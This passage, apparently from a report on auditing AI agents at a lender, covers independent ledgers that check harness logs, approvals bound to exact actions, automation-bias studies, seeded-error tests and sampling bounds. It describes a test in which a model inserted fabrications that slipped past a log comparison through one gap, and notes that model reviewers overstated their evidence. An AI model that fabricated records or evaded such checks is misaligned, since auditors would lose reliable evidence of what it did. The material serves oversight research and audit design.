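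The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and say whether anything besides the agent's own words supported them. A mechanical rule then identified who had written each passage. The share of quotations for which the models claimed such support was 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher than the share identified by the rule. An internal auditor who asks a language model to review a log should therefore not accept the model's own estimate of how well it has checked.

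### Testing an independent record

The ledger covers two things that a harness cannot avoid doing: exchanging messages with the model and acting on its surroundings. Software outside the harness records the messages, the programs started and the files changed. Other software then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. The harness omitted anything that appears only in the ledger, and fabricated or rewrote anything that appears only in its own record.

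Dai and colleagues tested this as an auditor would use it, on one unfamiliar record at a time:

| Records | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set, five formats | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three formats | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |

The false alarms on the held-out set are harder to interpret. The comparison needs exemptions because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes through the model, such as the output of the last tool in a run. It flagged 37 of the 115 clean records with only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, and one with all the exemptions. But the researchers wrote some exemptions after seeing these records, so an auditor could not expect as few false alarms as the lower figure suggests.

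The GPT-5.5 runs avoid this problem because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the runs began. The check for fabrications and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records. When the researchers compared 199 clean records from the two sets with the ledger of a different task, the check flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lenient to flag anything. They later applied the same rules to the other two harnesses and found 52 of 56 alterations, and that check again flagged no clean records.

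The check for omissions correctly reported missing content in 15 of the 84 clean records. All 15 came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers had not modified. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for one call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Including calls rejected for other reasons, 19 of the 28 SWE-agent records omitted a total of 37 of the 412 tool calls made in those runs, yet each record looked orderly and complete.

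An investigator using such a record to learn what an agent had attempted would get the wrong answer, even though nobody had tried to deceive anyone and a refused call may do no harm. The researchers found that 33 of the 365 unaltered records from all three sets of runs would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

They also gave a language model the comparison's rules and asked it to add a fabrication to each of 100 records without being detected. The model succeeded 35 times by exploiting one gap. After a one-line fix, the comparison caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but the stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

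In another test, the harness wrote a false test result in the record and gave the model the same result, so the ledger of messages also contained the falsehood. The record of programs started outside the model exposed it in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. A log of conversations with a model would therefore not be enough by itself to detect such a falsehood.

The tasks were short programming jobs of at most seven minutes, and one group ran everything. The ledger shows whether the last program in a run succeeded or failed, but not whether the harness recorded that program's output correctly. It also proves little if the harness can reach the model by another route or write to the ledger itself. The researchers blocked both in the GPT-5.5 runs, but they still had to trust whoever operated the ledger.

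### Matching two records at the lender

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing its record with the agent's. The lender could begin with a list like this one:

| Action | Usual writer | Second writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a refusal letter | Loan software | Mailing firm |
| Paying out a loan | Loan software | Bank that transfers the money |
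| Querying an applicant's credit history | Agent's harness | Credit bureau |
| Emailing an employer | Agent's harness | Mail gateway |
| Calling a hosted model | Agent's harness | Model vendor |

No one outside the lender normally sees an officer review an application. The mailing firm can confirm that a refusal letter went out, but not that anyone looked at the application first. The auditor has to rely on the loan software for evidence of the review, and that software is independent of the AI team but not of the lender.

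The lender then matches the records in both directions. Suppose the mailing firm logged 3,012 refusal letters in March and the loan software recorded 3,009 refusals. The totals differ by three, but when the auditors match individual letters to decisions, they find 3,006 pairs, six letters without a decision and three decisions without a letter. They therefore have nine mismatches to investigate.

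Two of the six letters are reprints of damaged ones. Three date from an afternoon when the loan software was down and officers worked on paper, so they can't be resolved unless those papers are found. The last went out on a day when the decision record was complete, but no officer had reviewed the application, so this letter alone contradicts the lender's claim. Of the three decisions without a letter, two reached the mailing firm on 1 April, and the applicant in the third case never heard from the lender.

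The auditors could explain the three letters from the outage only because someone had logged when it began and ended. A separate monitoring system should record these times, because software that has failed cannot record its own failure. Without them, auditors could mistake missing records for a period when the system made few decisions.

The lender should write its exemptions, such as the one for reprints, before it sees the month's mismatches. Otherwise, it might invent an exemption to excuse an embarrassing mismatch. The auditors can also test the matching by comparing March's letters with February's decisions. If almost everything still matches, the matching rules are too loose.

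Software should do the matching, and people should investigate what it finds. When Dai and colleagues gave their model readers the ledger along with the record, the readers named the fault no more often. The researchers did not ask readers who had the ledger to look for alterations, so it might still help with that.

### Cost, privacy and independence

The computing overhead is small. The software built by Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event and stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. The lender's 20,000 events a month, two for each application, would take up about 10 megabytes. The researchers estimated that, at assumed prices, blockchain checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network or $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. The ledger in the study by Dai and colleagues delayed each call to a model by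 about a millisecond. It needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. Neither group measured the staff time needed to investigate mismatches, which would probably be the lender's main expense.

Keeping a second record also creates a second copy of personal data. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* recommends tamper evidence only for the records an audit depends on, not for everything an agent does.

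Bindschaedler and colleagues keep sensitive content outside the hash chain and encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three loans can receive three keys and read nothing else. But the software derives these keys from a key for the whole batch, so an auditor who obtains the batch key can read every event in the batch. For the same reason, destroying one event's key does not erase that event while the batch key still exists. The researchers do not claim that destroying keys satisfies EU data protection law.

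Shared accounts can make even an accurate independent record useless, as the extra email in Zhao's case showed. The lender's auditors will face the same problem if its agent and officers all use one mailbox, so the agent needs its own account. Officers who share a login at a branch create a similar problem, because an approval recorded under that login doesn't identify who gave it.

Under Zhao's model, a second writer may also belong to the same company, provided the audited team cannot alter the record. Such a record can expose mistakes and misconduct by the AI team, but it offers little protection against a manager who controls both teams or an administrator with access to both databases. Dai and colleagues faced the same problem because whoever ran their ledger could have rewritten it, so they retrieved the model vendor's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched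 the ledger exactly. When they later added the other two harnesses, the vendor returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

The lender has a better outside check on letters than on most other actions, because the mailing firm charges for each letter and so has its own reason to count them accurately. But the firm can log only what reaches it, and as a supplier it wants to keep the lender's business. The auditors should get the log directly from the firm, because if the AI team downloads the file and passes it on, the team could edit the record meant to check its work.

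## Recording human intervention and testing whether it works

The lender can match every refusal letter to an earlier decision to show that an officer acted on each application before the letter went out. But it has also told its regulator that officers can overrule the AI system. To support that claim, it needs evidence that an officer who disagreed could have changed the outcome, and that officers notice when a recommendation is wrong.

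In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework for human oversight that came out of a 2025 computer science seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms, so the lender cannot use a count of reviews to show that its oversight is effective.

### Five kinds of intervention

An officer who accepts a recommendation does something quite different from a manager who switches the system off, and a lender may be equipped for one but not the other. For each kind of intervention, a person needs certain information, authority, time and technical means:

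| Intervention | Information | Authority | Time | Technical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval: accepting a recommendation | Application, supporting documents, recommendation, alerts | To approve or refuse a loan of that size | Enough to assess the case before a letter or payment goes out | Software that holds the case until the officer decides |
| Override: deciding against it | The same, plus the main factors behind the recommendation | To disagree without a manager's consent | The same, plus time to check a disputed fact | A decision field that takes precedence over the recommendation |
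| Escalation: passing the case on | What is in doubt and who can settle it | To refer any case; the recipient needs authority to settle it | An answer before the applicant's deadline | A queue that pauses the case |
| Stopping: halting the system | Patterns across many cases, such as a jump in refusals | To halt it without waiting for a committee | Minutes rather than days | A switch that also holds recommendations already in the queue |
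| Reversal: undoing a past decision | A list of affected cases, with their original inputs | To reopen closed cases | Before the applicant suffers a loss | Stored inputs and model versions; a way to recall letters or payments |

For every intervention, the lender should record what was on the person's screen and for how long, which options they had, what they chose and why, and whether the system carried out the decision. The options help show whether a choice reflects the person's own judgment. If an officer can refuse a loan with one click but needs a manager's code to approve it against the system's advice, a refusal is weak evidence that the officer agreed with the system.

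A lender can easily forget to record whether an intervention took effect. Suppose an officer overrides a refusal at 14:05, but an overnight update copies the AI system's original recommendation back into the loan software. The override entry is genuine, but the applicant receives a refusal letter anyway. For a stop, the lender should record the time of the command and the time of the last recommendation after it. For an escalation, it should record who accepted the case and what they decided, since a case that nobody picked up also leaves an entry reading "escalated". For a reversal, it should record anything it could not undo.

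Screen time is limited evidence of how carefully an officer read a document. An officer who has a payslip open for four seconds has probably not read it carefully, but ten minutes on screen does not establish careful reading, because the officer may have left the desk.

The person who notices a problem may not be the one who fixes it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents. In one case, the person noticed that measurements stayed on a grid of 0.05 mm although the minimum step was set to 0.01 mm, and an agent then corrected the software. Across the experiments, 59–68% of corrections involved two or more participants in introducing, noticing or fixing the error, and the person made only one of the fixes. A log that recorded only who changed the code would have missed most of the human contribution.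 The lender should record both the officer who reports a strange income figure and the developer who repairs the payslip reader.

### An approval for one exact action

In Zhao's email case, a click on "confirm" in a chat window did not count as authorisation. The lender would face the same problem if its agent asked an officer, "May I email the employer?" A click would show only that someone using the officer's account pressed a button. The agent could still change the recipient or the attachment before sending. The lender can bind the approval to the exact email in four steps:

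1. The agent submits the recipient and the attachment to an authorisation server that it does not control.
2. The server shows both to the officer, who signs in and approves them.
3. The server issues a grant that contains the recipient, the attachment's hash and an expiry time.
4. The mail gateway computes the hash of the file it receives and compares the email with the grant. If anything differs, or the grant has expired, it blocks the email.

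Zhao proves, in the same simple model, that this kind of record is necessary. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action and the details that determine its effect. An auditor cannot return "supported" if the approval appears only in the agent's own log, or if the server's log omits the recipient. Current guidance only partly reflects this. According to Zhao, a 2026 Internet-Draft on agent identity states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", but its minimum list of audit fields omits details such as the recipient.

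A bound approval still does not show what the officer understood. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a permission prompt for running `python3 setup.py`. The command is exact and looks routine, but approving it also authorises any code in the script. The lender should therefore show officers both the command and its effect, such as "replace the recorded income of €2,150 with €2,750".

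An action can also be harmless by itself but harmful after earlier ones. The lender may allow its agent to query the credit bureau and to email employers, but an email that quotes the bureau's file would reveal the applicant's debts to her employer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes four things that an approval screen can add to a bare request: the action's arguments, the policy that applies, the history of earlier actions, and the combined consequence of all the actions. An officer who saw only the email's arguments would know its recipient and text but might not recognise that the text came from the bureau's file.

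### Approving one action or a batch

Asking a person to approve every action can wear down their attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases through a setting that removes all prompts, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. All 290 reports describe problems, so they cannot show how often approval works well.

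A high approval rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than from growing trust. A 99% approval rate among the lender's officers could mean that the agent's requests are excellent or that the officers have stopped reading them.

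*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a trade-off between fatigue and security in the available designs. An "always allow" setting saves effort but quietly widens what the agent can do. Approving a whole plan replaces many small approvals with one. Software could also screen actions by risk and interrupt only for the dangerous ones. This is the only design the paper describes as offering both low fatigue and high security, but it found no deployed product that had adopted it. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes the simpler measure of showing in each prompt whether the action can be undone and requiring an extra confirmation if it can't.

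Zhao favours having a person approve a defined batch through the authorisation server. An officer could approve 20 emails with fixed text to 20 named employers, and the approval would expire at 17:00. A twenty-first email would need a new approval, so an auditor could check the batch as strictly as 20 separate approvals. Permission to "send any emails needed today" would save the officer the same effort but leave the auditor with nothing definite to compare the emails against.

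A batch is appropriate if one judgement can cover everything in it. The 20 emails differ only in name and address, so the lender could allow batches for income checks. Refusals differ in income, debts and documents, and R-2 already requires a separate estimate for each.

### How many decisions pass before someone stops the system

The lender handles 10,000 applications a month, or about 60 an hour over 21 working days of eight hours. Suppose the model starts to misread incomes at 10:00. The dashboard raises an alert 30 minutes later, a manager takes 45 minutes to assess it, and stopping the system takes another 15. The number of further decisions is the hourly rate multiplied by the total delay:

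60 × (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 90

Some of these 90 decisions will be right despite the fault, and others will need reversing. The system stopped at 11:30, so if the mailing firm collects refusal letters at 15:30, the lender can hold all the affected ones. Money already paid out on wrongly approved loans is harder to recover.

Assessment is the longest delay here. If the first person to see the alert is allowed to pause the system before assessing the alert, the lender makes only 45 further decisions. But each false alarm would then leave officers working without recommendations for 45 minutes. To find out which delay to reduce, the lender needs a record of four times: when the fault began, when the alert appeared, when someone gave the stop command, and when the last recommendation went out. Investigators usually have to work out the first afterwards. The lender can test the rest in a drill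 by sending a false alert to a copy of the system.

A similar calculation can test a claim about reviews. In the refusal of 14 March, the officer decided 5 minutes and 42 seconds after opening the application. Sixty such reviews an hour would keep almost six officers busy without a break. If the staff rota lists only three, they can spend at most three minutes on each application on average, even if the training manual requires more.

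How much human review a system needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At the lender's volume, the difference would be 960 reviews a month. The paper also cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation, so the number of reviewers limits many systems besides the lender's.

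### Whether reviewers catch errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Few working systems would be wrong in 30% of cases, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic.

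In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green used such findings to criticize these policies. He surveyed 41 of them and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight functions they are assigned. He also argued that requiring oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shift blame from the institution to the human overseer. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. A lender could accept the demand for evidence without agreeing that oversight usually fails.

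The experiment closest to the lender's situation partly supports his criticism. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and the bankers' pay depended on how much a chosen borrower repaid. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

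The participants followed the fair AI as much as the generic one. Those who used the generic AI made choices that discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove bias by nationality. Participants did not accept the advice blindly. When the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the AI. They often overrode the fair AI to choose the kind of applicant they preferred. The task was artificial, since the "borrowers" were playing an online game for small sums, but the results show that a high override rate is not good evidence of effective oversight. The lender's auditors should also compare which applicants benefit from overrides.

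More recent experiments have tested whether physicians catch language models' errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training, who assessed six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while some of the other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower, despite their training and their freedom to ignore ChatGPT.

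In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions on skin conditions. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

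In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the citations, so some physicians may have found a source supportive because the AI had already convinced them. Still, a lender that adds citations to its recommendations should test them, because a quotation from the credit policy might make a wrong refusal look well founded.

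The study also suggests a better way to record the officer's judgement. R-2 requires an officer's own estimate, but the officer on 14 March opened the recommendation and the application together. If the loan software hid the recommendation until the officer had entered an estimate, the record would contain both that estimate and the final decision. Auditors could then count how often officers changed their minds and in which direction.

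Small amounts of extra work can also influence a reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Many companies would ask officers to write a reason only when they override the system. This makes agreeing easier, so R-2 is right to require a reason for every refusal.

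Better displays may save time without improving accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that browses the web. In the first, the agent's log recorded that it had added three items to a shopping basket, and a participant believed the log although the basket contained only two. The last study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they felt more confident that the agent was right. The groups were too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the lender should not treat its officers' confidence as a measure of how well they review.

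### When oversight works better

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker evidence of bias or none. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with only 20 residents, likewise found that more advanced training seemed to protect against automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which physicians' notes showed no detectable sign of copying from the chatbot's assessments. The trial does not show whether the physicians would have caught an error.

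Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group received a warning that combined ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks with a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4–13.9). The lender could try a similar signal, but it would fail if the other models made the same mistake as the first.

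HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied consumer credit decisions, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. A loan officer can ring an applicant whose income fell because of parental leave, whereas a scoring model may have only the lower figure. That is a reason to give officers time and discretion in such cases rather than asking them to confirm thousands of easy ones.

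Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. On 14 March, they would apply as follows:

- *Information availability.* Officer 417 could open the payslip, so the evidence was there.
- *Information detection.* The alert about the unclear image was on the screen, but the officer may not have noticed it among other messages.
- *Information interpretation.* The officer had to know that an unclear image could mean a wrong income, and not merely a poor scan.
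- *Oversight capability.* The officer had authority to lend the amount, but also needed the skill and willingness to question the figure.
- *Intervention feasibility.* Opening the payslip and correcting the income had to be possible in the time available.

The record shows that the first condition held and that the officer did not open the payslip. It does not show which of the other conditions failed, so the auditors would have to interview the officer or watch similar cases being decided. If the officer had a target of 20 decisions an hour, that could explain the failure. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

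Motivation is also a practical problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes and concentrate on borderline cases. The lender could give officers more time for applications near the 15% refusal threshold, but it would then need another way to catch mistakes on applications scored far from it.

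Officers deciding single cases also cannot easily notice that refusals have doubled in one region. The Dagstuhl framework therefore has separate levels for real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns and may retrain the model, and compliance oversight. Organisations use its template to name the people, tools and powers at each level. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They tried it in four fields to see whether it was usable and helpful, not to measure whether it prevents harm.

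### Seeded-error tests

The lender can measure how often its officers catch wrong recommendations by placing known wrong ones among the real ones. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way with threat image projection, in which software adds the picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software reveals whether it was artificial. Because the software records which bags contain an artificial threat, it can calculate how many each screener catches. Ordinary records cannot provide this figure, because nobody knows how many real threats went unnoticed.

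At the lender, the internal auditors could prepare 40 seeded applications from closed cases. For each one, they would disguise the applicant, establish the right decision and attach a wrong recommendation. Officers would know that the tests take place but not which applications are seeded. The loan software would hold the decisions on these applications so that no letter or payment goes out. The auditors would also arrange in advance to exclude these decisions when matching decisions with letters, because otherwise the test would create up to 40 unexplained mismatches. Before the test starts, they would define what counts as catching the error, for example either making the right final decision or escalating the case and identifying the problem.

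Suppose the officers catch 28 of the 40 errors, or 70%. The 95% interval for their true catch rate is 55–82%. If 500 of the month's 10,000 real recommendations are wrong and officers catch them at the same 70% rate, they miss about 150, even though the log correctly records that an officer reviewed every application. At the ends of the interval, they would miss about 90 or 227.

This estimate assumes that the seeded errors resemble the real ones. A breakdown shows how much depends on it:

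| Error | Seeded | Caught | Real errors in the month (assumed) | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread income, with an alert | 15 | 14 | 50 | 3 |
| Misread income, without an alert | 15 | 8 | 350 | 163 |
| Debt counted twice | 10 | 6 | 100 | 40 |
| All | 40 | 28 | 500 | about 207 |

With this mix of real errors, about 207 would pass instead of 150, because the auditors seeded too many of the easy kind. The rate for each row is rough because it is based on only 10 or 15 cases. The auditors should base the mix on past complaints and corrections, but these won't include errors that nobody noticed. The total of 500 is also an estimate, which the lender would have to get from a separate check of recommendations.

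The test also needs correct recommendations, because an officer who overruled everything would catch all 40 errors but refuse many good applicants. Chanda and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both how often physicians resisted wrong advice and how often they accepted correct advice when their own answer was wrong. The lender could add 40 seeded cases with correct recommendations and count how many the officers overrule.

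The interval assumes that the 40 cases are independent. If one tired officer accounts for nine of the 12 misses, the result describes that officer more than the department, and the true uncertainty is larger. Officers may also read more carefully in the first week of March if they expect a test then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. A few seeded cases every week would therefore represent normal work better than a single annual test.

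### Claims of human review at Uber, Ola and Cigna

Courts and journalists have examined claims of human review without any such test. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber had made such decisions when it closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

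Uber said it was disappointed and maintained that its decisions rested on meaningful human review. It added that the rulings concerned only a few drivers and events between 2018 and 2020. In a related ruling, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain automated processing such as the fraud scores it gave drivers. Both companies had argued that explanations would expose trade secrets, but the court considered it disproportionate to withhold them for that reason. The Ola case was more about disclosure than reviewers. The Uber case is closer to the lender's, because a list of employees who signed off decisions did not convince the court that they had really decided anything.

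At the US health insurer Cigna, the evidence was the time doctors spent on each refusal. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. Software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors then signed the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, compared with 28,500 hours at the pace of the lender's officer on 14 March.

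Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, did not use AI, and reviewed claims after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. An average of 1.2 seconds is very strong evidence that doctors did not read each patient's file. It does not prove that the refusals were wrong, because a mismatch between two codes may need little medical judgement.

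The lender's auditors can make the same calculation from the opening and decision times in the loan software. They should do it separately for each officer, because a department that averages five minutes per application may still include someone who refuses applications in ten seconds.

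## Sampling cases and reconstructing decisions

The loan software can time every review, but somebody has to read the file to judge whether an officer's estimate fits the applicant's payslip. Reading all of a month's files would take the lender's auditors thousands of hours, so they read a sample and use it to draw conclusions about the rest.

By September 2028 the lender has extended its review policy to approvals, so version 2 of R-2 requires an officer to give their own estimate and reason before any decision letter goes out. In October the internal auditors check whether this control worked for September's 10,000 decisions.

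### Design and operating effectiveness

A control can fail because it is badly designed or because people do not follow it. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, requires auditors to test for each separately. The test of design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its purpose if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. The test of operating effectiveness is whether it ran as designed and such people operated it. The standard covers external audits of controls over financial reporting, but the distinction applies equally well to a loan review.

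The refusal of 14 March resulted from a design failure. Officer 417 did everything R-2 required, but R-2 did not require anyone to open a payslip, even after an alert about it. An auditor who checked only whether officers followed R-2 would have passed this file. An operating failure occurs when an officer breaks the rule, for example by typing the same estimate for every applicant.

Auditors often test the design of a control with a walkthrough. They follow one application from its arrival to the decision letter, using the same screens and documents as the staff, and ask the staff at each step what they think they have to do. At the lender, an auditor picks an application with an unclear payslip and finds that the software lets an officer decide without opening the payslip. The auditors can report this flaw before they sample any cases, and the finding stands even if every review they later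 sample was completed correctly.

In their list of checks for the AI Act, Buscemi and colleagues have the assessor confirm that a person can manually take control of the system at any time during operation. The lender's auditors can test this by overriding the recommendation on a dummy application and seeing which letter the software prepares. The test shows that the override works, but only September's files can show whether officers used it when they should have that month.

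### Setting the scope and obtaining the full list

Before opening any file, the auditors write down the policy version, the period and what will count as a deviation, as they would for any auditable claim. Under their definition, a file deviates from R-2 if the officer's estimate is missing, was entered after the decision, or could not have come from the documents in the file.

The auditors then need a complete list of decisions, including any that the AI system's log missed. The mailing firm sends them its September dispatch log, which lists 10,000 decision letters. Before drawing a sample, they compare the letters with the loan software's records, looking for letters without a record and records without a letter.

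Software can check part of R-2 on all 10,000 decisions: whether an estimate exists, whether it was made before the decision, and whether the officer had authority for a loan of that size. Sampling these points would save almost no work. The auditors spend their reading time judging whether the estimate could have come from the documents.

### Random and risk-based samples

*Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), distinguishes statistical from judgmental sampling. Examiners select a statistical sample at random, so they can draw conclusions about the whole population. In a judgmental sample, they pick items where they expect trouble, so they may find more problems but cannot estimate how common those problems are.

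In one of the handbook's invented examples, a bank has 100 doubtful commercial loans, and examiners check a sample to see whether it should have stopped counting the interest as income. They take all four loans in the two riskiest categories and ten from each of the others, and find five errors among the 24. That is 21%, but it is a poor guide to the error rate among all 100 loans, because four of the errors were in the two categories checked in full and only one was among the other 20 loans. The examiners may report five errors in a sample of 24, but they must not turn this into a percentage of the portfolio.

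The lender's auditors use both methods and keep the results separate. They draw 60 files at random from the full list and save the random numbers so that a colleague can repeat the selection. Officers decided 500 of the month's applications in under a minute. A random sample of 60 would contain only about three of these, so the auditors draw another 40 files from the 500. Because they choose these 40 at random too, they can use them to estimate the failure rate among the fast decisions, but not among the other 9,500.

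### How many failures a clean sample leaves possible

Suppose a share *p* of all files deviates from the policy. A file chosen at random is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independently chosen files are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of finding no failures in a random sample of *n* cases would be less than 5%. For large samples, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

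| Files read, all clean | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 1,129 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 487 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Sixty clean files are therefore compatible with about 487 failures in 10,000 decisions. The sample is too small to exclude that many failures, but it doesn't show that they are likely. The OCC's examiners work in the opposite direction, first choosing the highest failure rate they would tolerate and then calculating the sample size. A tolerance of 5% requires 59 clean files. If they find any exceptions, they have to recalculate the upper bound on the failure rate. One exception in 60 files raises it to about 7.7%.

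To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, the auditors would need about 30,000 independent cases with no failures, or three months of the lender's applications. The formula assumes an unlimited population, so the required sample differs if they care only about September's 10,000 decisions. If one of those decisions were faulty, they would have to read 9,500 files to have a 95% chance of finding it, so sampling is a poor way to support a claim about every decision.

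The formula also holds only if auditors recognise every faulty file they read. If they catch only 70% of them, the bound after 60 apparently clean files rises from 4.9% to 7.0%. The lender could measure the auditors' catch rate with seeded errors, as it does for its officers.

### Model updates and correlated failures

A model update during the month splits the sample between two versions. If the lender introduced a new version on 25 September, only about 14 of the 60 files would come from the last five working days of the month. If all 14 were clean, the upper bound for decisions made with the new version would be 19%. The other 46 may be weak evidence about those decisions, because officers who had learned the old model's mistakes may not yet know the new one's. By the time the auditors had collected 30,000 cases, the lender might well have changed the model again.

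When auditors select files in groups, correlated failures make each file less informative. Suppose they take 20 files from each of three officers for convenience. An officer who ignores the policy probably does so in most files, so 60 clean files would amount to little more than three observations. If six of the lender's 12 officers ignore the policy, auditors who pick three at random still have a 9% chance of picking only officers who follow it. The clean files therefore could not rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that half the officers ignore the policy.

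Drawing individual files at random from the whole month avoids this problem, but only for conclusions about that month. The sample cannot show that October will be similar, because one fault can affect hundreds of decisions at once. The mislabelled income field in March affected no decisions until the lender began using it, after which it affected 420.

### Inspecting the files

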